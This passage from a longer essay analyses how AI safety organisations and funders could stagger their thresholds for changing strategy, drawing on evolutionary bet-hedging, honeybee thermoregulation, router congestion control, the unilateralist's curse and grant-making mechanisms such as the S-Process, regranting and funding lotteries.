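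A 10 per cent chance of such a mistake is plausible when most of the evidence comes from one benchmark or one evaluator. But recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast, and an error in that direction can do more harm. Suppose the shared estimate is 40 per cent when it should be 90. With a shared threshold of 50 per cent, no organisation has switched and the expected benefit is 0.100, whereas with staggered thresholds four have switched and it is 0.647. If 40 per cent is correct, staggering is still better, with an expected benefit of 0.718 compared with 0.600 for the shared threshold.

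### Doubt about the estimate

Leaders who think their estimate may be mistaken could adjust it. Suppose their estimate is 90 per cent, and they think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is correct and a 10 per cent chance that the correct figure is 50 per cent. Their overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 per cent. At 86 per cent, moving nine organisations is about as good as moving ten, as the earlier calculation found.

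The arithmetic in this objection is correct. In the model, a possible mistake matters only because it changes the overall probability. If the organisations have already lowered their estimate to allow for a mistake, holding one back for the same reason counts the doubt twice.

But when returns diminish, a shared threshold of 50 per cent isn't justified even if the estimate already allows for every doubt. Suppose that estimate is 70 per cent. All ten organisations switch under the shared threshold, for an expected benefit of 0.700, while only seven switch under the staggered thresholds, for 0.750. The expected benefit is highest, at 0.760, when eight switch.

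The ideal thresholds are the points at which each further move starts to do more good than harm. For ten organisations with square-root returns, they are 14, 29, 36, 42, 47, 53, 58, 64, 71 and 86 per cent. Most of these are fairly close to 50, and even the most reluctant organisation should move at 86 per cent instead of waiting for 95. The evenly spaced thresholds did slightly worse at a correct estimate of 90 per cent because they were spread too widely for these returns.

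In practice, an estimate may leave out some uncertainty. A forecast's probability may hold only if its model is correct, and ten leaders who read the forecast may each suppose that somebody else has checked the model. Widely spread thresholds can make up for this, but only crudely, because they give the same protection however carefully the forecast was made. It would be better to estimate the chance of a mistake explicitly and then choose a spread that suits the returns.

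The calculation also leaves out what the field learns from an organisation that keeps the old strategy. As in Zollman's models, that organisation may produce evidence that the switch was wrong.

### When one organisation is too few

The case for staggering is much weaker if a strategy needs a critical mass. Suppose that a strategy achieves nothing with fewer than three organisations, and that returns otherwise follow the square root as before. If nine of the ten organisations switch at an estimate of 90 per cent, the one that stays no longer provides any insurance.

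| | All ten switch | Nine switch, one stays | Seven switch, three stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit if 90% is correct | 0.900 | 0.854 | 0.808 |
| Expected benefit if 50% is correct | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0.692 |

Having organisations switch one at a time now does worse in both cases. An organisation that stays with the old strategy achieves nothing, and the new strategy lacks its contribution. Switching early also lowers the expected benefit. At an estimate of 20 per cent, two organisations have already switched, which is too few to make the new strategy work, so the expected benefit is 0.716, compared with 0.800 if none had switched.

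Keeping three organisations together restores the protection but has a greater downside, so it is worthwhile only if there is more than about a 32 per cent chance that the correct figure is 50. The three should therefore switch together once the overall estimate, including any doubt, reaches 77 per cent. This combines the two deliberate arrangements, since each block of organisations uses one agreed threshold but thresholds differ between blocks.

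If each strategy needed at least six of the ten organisations, a single agreed threshold of 50 per cent would be best, because the field could support only one strategy. Sharing that threshold by accident would be riskier, because no organisation would know whether enough others would switch too.

This is hard to apply to the eight people left in agent foundations groups after MIRI's pivot. If they can preserve the main ideas and train successors, a few people are enough to protect the field in case the switch was a mistake. But asking one more tiny group to continue would achieve little if the work needs thirty people who talk to one another every week.

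### Animals that all face the same conditions

The rule that the share of effort should equal the probability also appears in evolutionary theory. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) describes animals that each choose between two actions, a and b. In 60 per cent of generations, every animal that chose a has three offspring and every animal that chose b has none. In the other 40 per cent, the results are reversed. Offspring behave like their parents.

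An animal that chooses *a* has 1.8 offspring on average, compared with 1.2 for one that chooses *b*. But if every animal always chooses *a*, the population dies out in the first bad generation. The population's chance of surviving ten generations is then 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6 per cent.

Suppose instead that each animal chooses a with probability f. The population's long-run growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

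log 3 + 0.6 log f + 0.4 log(1 − f).

Apart from the constant log 3, this is the same formula as the one for logarithmic returns, and its value is highest when f is 0.6. The population then grows by about 53 per cent a generation in the long run, compared with only about 12 per cent when f is 0.9.

This result depends on all the animals facing the same conditions. Brennan and Lo show that if each animal's luck is independent of the others', they should all choose *a*, and a large population would grow by 80 per cent a generation. AI safety organisations face both shared and independent risks. If advanced AI arrives in three years, every plan that needs ten years will fail, so it makes sense to spread effort across different assumptions about timelines. The risk that a lead researcher will resign is mostly independent across organisations, so it gives them much less reason to choose a strategy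 that looks worse.

Mixing also stops being useful when the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one. If the right action produced five offspring and the wrong one four, Brennan and Lo's condition implies that every animal should choose action a. Similarly, if most of the work done for short timelines would still be useful under long ones, as Greenblatt expects, a field has less reason to stagger its switch.

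One limit of the comparison with evolution is that the logarithm comes from repeating the same gamble over many generations, with each result multiplying the last. Investors call the equivalent rule the Kelly criterion, and Brennan and Lo note that it is best only for people with one particular attitude to risk. A field that faces one major change of strategy is not repeating a gamble, so the comparison is no reason to think that the field's returns are logarithmic.

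Second, random choice works well in a large population but less well among ten organisations. If each switched with 90 per cent probability, all ten would switch about 35 per cent of the time. Fixed thresholds would guarantee that one stayed.

### How bees and routers avoid overreacting

Honeybees have something close to staggered thresholds. Their brood develops best at about 35°C, and when the nest gets too warm, some workers fan their wings to ventilate it. A queen usually mates with many males, and daughters of different fathers tend to start fanning at different temperatures. If every worker started and stopped at the same temperature, the nest would keep alternating between too cold and too hot.

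*Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (Jones et al., 2004) found that nest temperatures were more stable when the workers had several fathers. *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest* (Vennaas, 2005), an account for Dutch beekeepers, describes the experiments in more detail. The first compared four colonies whose workers all had the same father with four whose queens had mated naturally. Both groups averaged 35°C over four weeks, but the temperature ranged from 33.8 to 36.2°C in the single-father colonies and only from 34.6 to 35.4°C in the others. When the researchers heated the surroundings to 40°C for an hour, the temperature fluctuated almost four times as much in the single-father colonies.

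A third experiment tested the explanation. The researchers warmed two colonies, each with five fathers, from 25 to 40°C and used DNA to identify the fathers of the bees fanning at the entrance. Some fathers' daughters did much more of the fanning than others. *Genotypic trade-off between appetitive and aversive capacities in honeybees* also reports that bees with different fathers respond to heat at different thresholds. Graham, Myerscough and Jones reproduced the pattern with two simulations in *Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature*, but some of the same researchers were involved, so this support is not fully independent.

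The first experiment was small, and its single-father colonies also differed from the others in having artificially inseminated queens. Foo (2011), in *Effects of Genetic Diversity on thermoregulation in Apis mellifera*, studied colonies whose queens had mated naturally with 20 to 37 males and found that colonies with more fathers did not keep a steadier temperature. Both results could be true if a few different thresholds provide most of the benefit.

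Bees may also have different thresholds for reasons unrelated to the good of the colony. *The Weak Worker Hypothesis* describes a test in which researchers blew hot air into two hives. The first bees to start fanning were the ones least able to tolerate heat. If the AI safety field doesn't plan its thresholds, the first organisations to switch might likewise be those under the most pressure, for instance because their grants are about to end, and not necessarily those best suited to the new work.

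Engineers have deliberately staggered responses to congestion in computer networks. A router keeps packets of data in a queue until it can send them on. When the queue is full, a simple router drops whatever arrives next. Many connections may then lose packets at the same time and all slow down, which leaves the line partly idle. Floyd and Jacobson (1993), in *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance*, call this "global synchronization".

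Their solution was to warn a few connections before the queue fills up. The router tracks the average length of the queue and compares it with two limits, which were 5 and 15 packets in one of their simulations. It drops nothing when the average is below the lower limit and every arriving packet when it is above the upper one. Between the limits it drops packets at random, with a probability that rises with the average and is about one in 50 at the halfway point. The connections therefore slow down at different times, even though they all follow the same rule when they lose a packet.

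In a simulation with four connections, this method kept the average queue short without making all the connections slow down together. In another with two connections, it achieved a better ratio of throughput to delay than dropping packets when the queue was full. These were small tests, and the method proved harder to use on real networks. *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management* (Baker and Fairhurst, 2015) explains that random early detection works well with suitable settings, but that those settings were difficult to predict. Its use remained limited, and the internet's main standards body stopped recommending it as the default. The body still recommended warning connections early, preferably with methods that adjust their own settings. A field that staggers its thresholds faces the same difficulty, because the right spread depends on returns that nobody has measured.

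Bees and routers also differ from AI safety organisations because each response reduces the need for the next one. A bee that starts fanning cools the nest, and a connection that slows down shortens the queue. But an organisation that switches to emergency policy work doesn't change whether the estimate that prompted the switch was correct. The comparison fits better when organisations respond to a shortage, such as a lack of people who can draft AI laws, because each new arrival reduces it.

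### Actions that affect everyone

The decisions discussed so far commit only an organisation's own staff and money, but some actions affect the whole field whichever organisation takes them. One group can publish a dangerous discovery that every other group wanted to keep secret, or start a political fight that makes all of them lose access to legislators. With staggered thresholds, the organisation with the lowest threshold decides for everyone whether to take such an action. If ten organisations with thresholds from 5 to 95 per cent could each take it, it would happen as soon as their shared estimate of the probability that it would help passed 5 per cent.

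Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this problem can arise even if everyone has the same threshold and wants only the common good. In their model, each agent estimates the value of an action and takes it if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. If the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, a single agent has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake and acts is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten.

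The agents can reduce the risk by all becoming more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best shared threshold for a case in which good and bad actions are equally common and the errors are about as large as the differences in the actions' true value. A single agent should act on any positive estimate, but two agents should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. The threshold rises with the number of agents because the action goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value by enough.

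Shared evidence makes this version of the problem less severe. If all ten agents had the same estimate, the chance of a mistaken action would be 16 per cent, the same as for a single agent. Relying on the same forecast is therefore less dangerous for an action that one group can impose on everyone than for a change of strategy. But this benefit disappears if thresholds differ, because the most eager member may act on an estimate that most of the group would consider too weak.

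The problem reverses when any one group can block an action. If an agreement needs ten signatures and the signatories' thresholds run from 5 to 95 per cent, it takes effect only when the estimate passes 95 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues cite United Nations Security Council vetoes as an example, though they acknowledge that some vetoes reflect national interests more than honest disagreement.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that when any one member of a group can act alone, or block the others from acting, the members should share what they know, vote, or defer to an existing institution. A majority vote follows the middle opinion instead of the most extreme one, and with five agents in the paper's model it comes close to the best possible result. People who lose the vote go along with it but don't have to change their minds, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought".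 In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The pause ended the following February, when they agreed on guidelines at a conference.

The strongest objection is that many valuable changes in history began with someone who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably disapproved. They accept that a rule of conformity might not have made history better overall. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection its main argument. One reply is that people may remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. Another is that most people in the past may have been too obedient, so a little extra rebellion brought them closer to the right amount.

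A group deciding whether to defy the others should also consider how easily it could undo any damage. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. By contrast, an organisation that writes an unpopular research paper mostly risks its own reputation.

A single change of strategy can include both kinds of decision. An organisation that moves its researchers into policy is mainly using its own resources, and the field can benefit if others move later or not at all. If it then sponsors a bill that turns politicians against the whole movement, as Leicht thinks happened with SB 1047, the other groups are harmed too, without having had a say. It therefore makes sense for organisations to move researchers at different thresholds but to agree on a threshold for sponsoring bills.

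| Condition | Best arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Returns diminish quickly and the old strategy may still be needed | Staggered thresholds | A few organisations can preserve much of its value |
| All organisations rely on one estimate that may be badly wrong | Staggered thresholds, unless the estimate already allows for this | A single mistake moves fewer of them |
| The estimate often rises and falls, and switching is expensive | Staggered thresholds | Small changes cause fewer reversals |
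| Returns hardly diminish, or most of the work is useful whichever assumption is right | One agreed threshold near 50% | Insurance costs more than it is worth |
| Each strategy needs several organisations, and the field is large enough for both | Blocks of organisations with different thresholds | Both strategies keep a critical mass |
| The field can support only one strategy | One agreed threshold near 50% | Splitting the field would make both fail |
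| One organisation's action affects everyone | One agreed threshold that gets stricter as the number of organisations grows, or a vote | The most eager organisation would otherwise decide |
| Estimates are independent and fall on both sides of the threshold, and coordination is expensive | Thresholds alike by accident are acceptable | Differences in the estimates already spread out the switches |

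## How could a field keep its thresholds different in practice?

If ten organisations all think a new strategy is 90 per cent likely to be right, the field can still gain by keeping one of them on the old strategy. But that organisation's leaders would think they had a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. They would have to explain this to their staff and donors, and would probably want to swap places with another organisation. An agreement to use different thresholds is therefore unlikely to last unless someone pays an organisation to keep the old strategy or gives it a mandate to do so.

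The cheapest way to keep thresholds different is to fund people who already think the majority is wrong. A theorist who believes in agent foundations, for example, needs a salary but doesn't need to be persuaded to work on it. However, most funders share the majority's view, so they need some way to fund work they wouldn't choose themselves.

### Reserving money for unfashionable work

A funder can set money aside for neglected approaches before it sees any applications. AI safety has a few small funds that do this, such as the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. According to Manifund, its first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. The fund promised at least $200,000 for 2026, while Coefficient Giving is on track to commit 5,000 times as much.

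The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made a larger change in 2024 by adding two tracks with their own evaluators (*S-Process Tracks*, 2026). The Freedom Track focuses on stopping AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track on using AI to help people with little power.

| Track | Planned for 2025 | Recommended in 2025 | Planned for 2026 | Recommended in 2026 |
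|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | $6–12 million | $15.0 million | $10–20 million | $13.5 million |
| Freedom | $2–4 million | $14.0 million | $2–4 million | $31.2 million |
| Fairness | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $2–4 million | $8.0 million |

The planned sums were not guaranteed, and the Fairness Track fell short of its minimum in 2025. The tracks in effect reserved influence for a different group of people, but they did not reserve money for particular topics, because every evaluator could support any eligible application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that the Freedom Track's evaluators directed $14 million that year, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million.

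This may protect a field better than a list of neglected topics would, because such a list soon goes out of date and gives applicants a reason to relabel their work. But this approach also means that nobody can count on the Freedom Track to keep any particular line of research alive.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also planned three rounds for 2026, of $2–4 million each, for work that its usual process may have overlooked. Two of them, on climate change and animal welfare, mostly widen the fund's range of causes. The third, on human self-enhancement, adds an alternative strategy for AI, because its organisers hope that more intelligent humans could keep pace with the technology.

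### When one enthusiastic evaluator is enough

The fund's method for dividing its money, the S-Process, favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone finds acceptable. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), evaluators first estimate how much good each applicant could do with each additional amount of money. In one early round, they had three settings for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between.

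A computer then simulates the evaluators taking turns giving away money. At each turn, an evaluator gives a small sum, $1,000 in that early round, to the applicant they think would do the most good with it. The evaluators look at the results, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their estimates until a deadline. The funders separately decide how much money to entrust to each evaluator and can adjust the final grants.

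In a simplified example, three evaluators have $200,000 each and give away $100,000 per turn. The table shows how much good they expect from an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | First evaluator | Second evaluator | Third evaluator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | 10, 8, 6 | 9, 8, 6 | 4, 3, 2 | 7.7, 6.3, 4.7 |
| Policy institute | 8, 6, 5 | 10, 7, 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 7.0, 5.0, 3.7 |
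| Theory group | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 5 | 3.0, 2.3, 1.7 |

The first evaluator gives to the laboratory, the second to the institute and the third to the theory group. Each evaluator repeats that choice on the second turn, so each applicant receives $200,000. If they had pooled their $600,000 and followed the average scores, the laboratory and the institute would have received $300,000 each and the theory group nothing.

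Some real grants follow this pattern. In 2025 the research programme Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems got $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track's evaluators and only $12,000 from the Main Track's. The network for agent foundations researchers got $244,000, none of it from the Fairness Track. The fund also includes a simulated evaluator that uses everyone's average scores, so work with broad support gets some money too. That evaluator directed about a tenth of the 2025 total.

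The process can protect an unpopular strategy only if at least one evaluator believes in it and the funders trust that evaluator with money. In the early round, Tallinn looked for evaluators with a variety of perspectives and chose them partly at random. One evaluator reported that most of the $9.6 million still went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, because most of the evaluators thought in that movement's terms.

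The process also takes a lot of work. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, an evaluator from the 2026 round complained that the promised 30 hours were far too few for about 200 applications, and that some colleagues' curves did not reflect their beliefs. One set of curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until the evaluator objected. The fund's staff replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 applications. The evaluator still thought the grants probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have with the same budget.

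### Separate grant-makers

Another way to get different judgements is to run several grant processes side by side. In 2023 Tallinn was the largest funder of both the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and Lightspeed Grants, which used different evaluators. Lightspeed decided first and recommended $9.6 million. The fund then recommended another $9.2 million, taking Lightspeed's decisions into account to avoid paying twice for the same work.

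Dustin Moskovitz provided $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026. He was already the field's largest donor through Coefficient Giving, so this brought in new judges for his money without adding a new funder. One donor was using more than one group to choose grants, the reverse of one advisory team choosing grants for several donors.

Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in July 2026, uses a version of the S-Process. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* explains that funders can choose which evaluators to follow and can bring their own. When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away, according to the platform's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*. A funder with $30 million and another with $10 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project. But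 Tallinn and Moskovitz are both funders here too, and at least two of the 15 evaluators also worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, so the two processes are less independent than they look.

Manifund gives individuals, called regrantors, their own budgets and lets them make grants without a committee. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few opportunities that others have missed. Its best example is Timaeus, a mathematical research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

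Manifund wrote this account to raise money and chose its successes in hindsight. A large later grant shows that another funder came to like the work, but not that the work reduced risk. Many of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies, so they may share assumptions that a committee of outsiders would not.

### Drawing lots

Some research funders award part of their budget by lottery. The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private funder in Germany, began doing this in 2017. It removes the weaker proposals, lets a panel award half the money to its favourites, and draws the other winners at random from the rest (Research Professional News, *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery, could randomised funding*). The British Academy has used a simpler version for small grants since 2022, in which every application above a quality threshold enters the draw.

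A lottery gives proposals a chance of funding even if no reviewer favours them. For example, a funder might have money for 20 of 100 acceptable proposals, and five of the 100 might take an approach that the review panel would never put in its top 20. If the funder draws all 20 at random, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one of the five wins. If the panel chooses the first ten and the funder draws the other ten from the remaining 90, the chance is 45 per cent.

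However, a lottery tends to reproduce the mix of acceptable proposals it draws from. If 95 per cent of them rely on the same assumption, about 95 per cent of the winners will too. A field that wants to be sure of funding a particular approach would have to hold a separate draw for it, which amounts to reserving money.

The evidence from these schemes is encouraging but limited. EMBO, a European organisation of life scientists, reported interim findings that the Volkswagen Foundation's lottery had widened the range of funded projects and encouraged riskier proposals. Thomas, Barnett and Emond found in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* that applications rose after the academy introduced its lottery, especially from Asian and British Asian researchers. A more varied group of applicants may bring more varied ideas, but the study did not measure the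 applicants' assumptions.

Lotteries also make it easier to learn what funding achieves. New Zealand's Health Research Council began to draw winners from a shortlist in 2013, and Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used the draw as an experiment in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They compared the output of winners and losers, 88 researchers in all, over an average of 3.8 years. A larger study of this kind could test whether grants for unfashionable safety research produce anything that would not have happened anyway.

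Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists several objections to lotteries. People might submit many careless applications hoping to get lucky, funders sometimes need to direct money to an emergency such as an epidemic, and the best proposals may be obvious. The last objection is weaker in AI safety, since experienced researchers in the *TASTE* study barely agreed on how to rank proposals. A lottery would suit cases like that of a $1 million fund in 2026. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but it had money for only 33 projects.

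### Reviewing strategy on different dates

Organisations can also avoid switching together by reviewing their strategies at different times. No AI safety funder appears to have staggered its reviews on purpose, but decision times already vary widely. BlueDot Impact takes five days on average to decide on its smallest grants, and the Transformative AI Fund aims for six to eight weeks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund holds its main round once a year and takes about five months from deadline to decision.

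If ten organisations each review their strategy once a year, the timing of the reviews determines how many of them a misleading benchmark result affects. When the reviews are spread evenly through the year, a result that stands for three months before anyone corrects it will affect only two or three. When all the reviews happen just after the result appears, it will affect all ten. But if the result is correct, the organisations with evenly spread reviews respond after six months on average, and the slowest takes nearly a year.

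Staggered reviews can also lead to an informational cascade, because later organisations will know what earlier ones decided. To benefit from different dates, organisations would need to write down their own estimates before looking at what the others had done.

A dominant funder could get a similar effect by making three-year grants and staggering them so that a third end each year. If the funder changed its mind completely, it could redirect only a third of the money in the first year, and the other grantees would have time to finish their work or find another donor. Coefficient Giving has made at least one three-year grant, $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact in 2025.

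### Keeping forecasts separate

All these arrangements work better if people know how much their judgements differ. An essay in Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* argues that the real benefit of forecasting comes when two people in the same room discover that their forecasts are 40 per cent apart. They may never discover this difference if they discuss the question before writing down their forecasts.

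The S-Process already records evaluators' estimates before and after discussion, and lets evaluators publish their own. Comparing the two versions would show how much discussion had made the estimates converge. Organisations could do the same with timelines by having leaders submit estimates privately before and after a meeting, then publishing both sets.

It would also help if people reported the view they formed on their own separately from the view they hold after considering others' opinions. Five leaders might put the chance of advanced AI within three years at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent on their own evidence. If a well-known forecaster then says 80 per cent and each leader moves halfway towards that figure, their estimates become 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65 per cent. Four leaders now meet a threshold of 50 per cent, when only one did before.

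An observer who saw only the final estimates would think that five people had independently arrived at an average of 55 per cent. An observer who also saw the original estimates could count the forecaster once, and a simple average of the six originals would be 38 per cent. The leaders can still act on their adjusted estimates, because the forecaster may know more than they do. The rule only stops other people from counting the forecaster five more times.

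*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests how to report such views in a sentence or two. For example, someone could say that they put their own numbers into a published model after half an hour's thought and got 2030, but did not check all of the model's assumptions. One reader of the post warned that people also react against those they distrust. If a prominent critic of current AI says that advanced AI is far away, people in the field may become more convinced that it is near. Someone listing their sources should therefore include people whose opinions they have discounted.

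These rules take little effort, but they depend on honesty and self-knowledge. Another reader found it hard to keep the two kinds of view separate because they tend to merge over time. Some of the best evidence is confidential, so an organisation may be able to publish its probability but not the reasons for it.

### Conditions for switching and for going back

An organisation can announce in advance what would make it change strategy and what would make it change back. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AGI in 2025, one reader proposed that it commit to returning to its broader work if AI investment fell below a set amount per year, or if models had not reached a set benchmark score by 2030. The reader thought this would reassure people in other fields that the change was reversible.

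Publishing the condition for switching strategy makes it harder for leaders to change it later. It also lets other organisations see whether everyone plans to switch at the same point. Setting the return condition well below the switching condition prevents needless reversals. An organisation that switches at 50 per cent and returns only below 30 would not switch back after a fall from 52 to 47.

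But benchmark conditions can quickly become useless. In 2025, a score of 90 per cent on FrontierMath might have looked like a demanding test for 2030. Models passed it by September 2026, so a promise to return if they failed it could never take effect, even if progress stopped the next day. Investment alone is no better, because it could collapse in a financial crisis while the technology kept improving. An organisation would have to revise its conditions regularly and publish each revision so that outsiders could tell an honest update from an excuse.

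Shared conditions would also bring back the problem they were supposed to solve. If every organisation promised to switch when METR's time horizon passed 50 hours, one mistaken measurement would make them all switch. Different thresholds would limit the effect of small errors. If five organisations set thresholds of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 hours, a reading of 60 hours when the true figure was 30 would wrongly switch only the one with the 40-hour threshold. But a reading of 200 hours would still make all five switch, so they would need different indicators as well.

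One organisation could watch how much research AI companies have automated, another could watch revenue, and a third could judge whether its own project was on schedule. These indicators would still be partly correlated, since a more capable model can affect all of them. But they would be less likely to share a flaw in how someone timed human experts or chose test questions.

A return condition is also useless if no one has kept the research going, so an organisation would have to keep a few specialists or pay another group to maintain it.

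### What the differences cost

Reserved money can keep weak work going, because a group that knows no one else is pursuing its strategy faces no competition. Funders could limit this by agreeing on milestones with each group when they award a grant. Theoretical research might take ten years to produce anything useful, so its milestones would have to test whether the group was making progress. The majority should not be the only judges, because they already think the strategy is a mistake.

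If AI really is about to become dangerous, an organisation on a three-year grant for slow research is doing the wrong work. An emergency clause could let it drop that research early, but if every grant had the same clause, a false alarm would release every organisation at once. Requiring two warnings from sources that use different evidence would reduce that risk but cause some delay.

Different judgements need not mean slow decisions, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants outside its main round. They approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Each person can approve grants alone, which may well be faster than waiting for a committee to agree.

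The power of funders is a more basic problem. If a few donors decide who holds the unpopular position, the field can rely on that position being held only while those donors tolerate it. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds declined to process some grants that evaluators had recommended, and its chief executive admitted that the process had caused confusion and delays. In October the fund withdrew a researcher's grant over public statements that it found objectionable. A funder is entitled to set such limits, and the fund says it does not want to support people who spread calls for violence. But an organisation that depends on one tolerant donor can still lose its funding if that donor changes its mind.

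### Many small experiments or the best bet?

A forum essay from 2026 argues that AI safety should spread its growing funds over many small, weakly correlated experiments, check the results after 6 to 12 months and expand whatever does unexpectedly well. According to the essay, the main danger when money was scarce was funding the wrong things, but now that money is plentiful, the greater danger is missing whole kinds of work because they do not fit funders' usual tests.

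When returns diminish, a funder can maximise expected value by spreading money across several approaches. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, making this point about ten worldviews, one of which looks five times as good as each of the others. With logarithmic returns, the best one should get 36 per cent of the money and the others about 7 per cent each. An experiment still isn't worth paying for just because it differs from the others.

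This argument needs at least rough estimates of how good each option is. A reader of *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* pointed out that someone who has no idea whether a cause does good or harm has no reason to support it, even as a hedge.

Experiments can also be worth more than their direct results because they help a funder decide where to put the rest of the money. Suppose a funder has $10 million and an established strategy that does 1 unit of good per $1 million. There are also ten unusual approaches, each with a 10 per cent chance of doing 5 units per $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of doing none. On average, each would do half as much good per dollar as the established strategy, so a funder who had to commit all the money at once would fund none of them.

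If a $100,000 trial can show whether an approach works, the funder can test all ten for $1 million and put the remaining $9 million into the best approach. The table excludes any good the trials themselves do.

| Plan | Expected good |
|---|---|
| All $10 million to the established strategy | 10 |
| Ten trials of approaches that succeed or fail independently | 32 |
| Ten trials of approaches that all depend on one assumption | 12.6 |
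| One trial, if all ten depend on one assumption | 13.9 |
| Ten trials whose results come too late to use | 9 |

The independent trials do best because there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one approach works. If all ten depend on the same assumption, nine of the trials are a waste of money. The figures also depend on small trials being informative, which is unlikely for a strategy that needs thirty people before it achieves anything. And the trials have to finish while there is still time to act on the results, so the case for them is weakest for anyone who expects advanced AI within a year.
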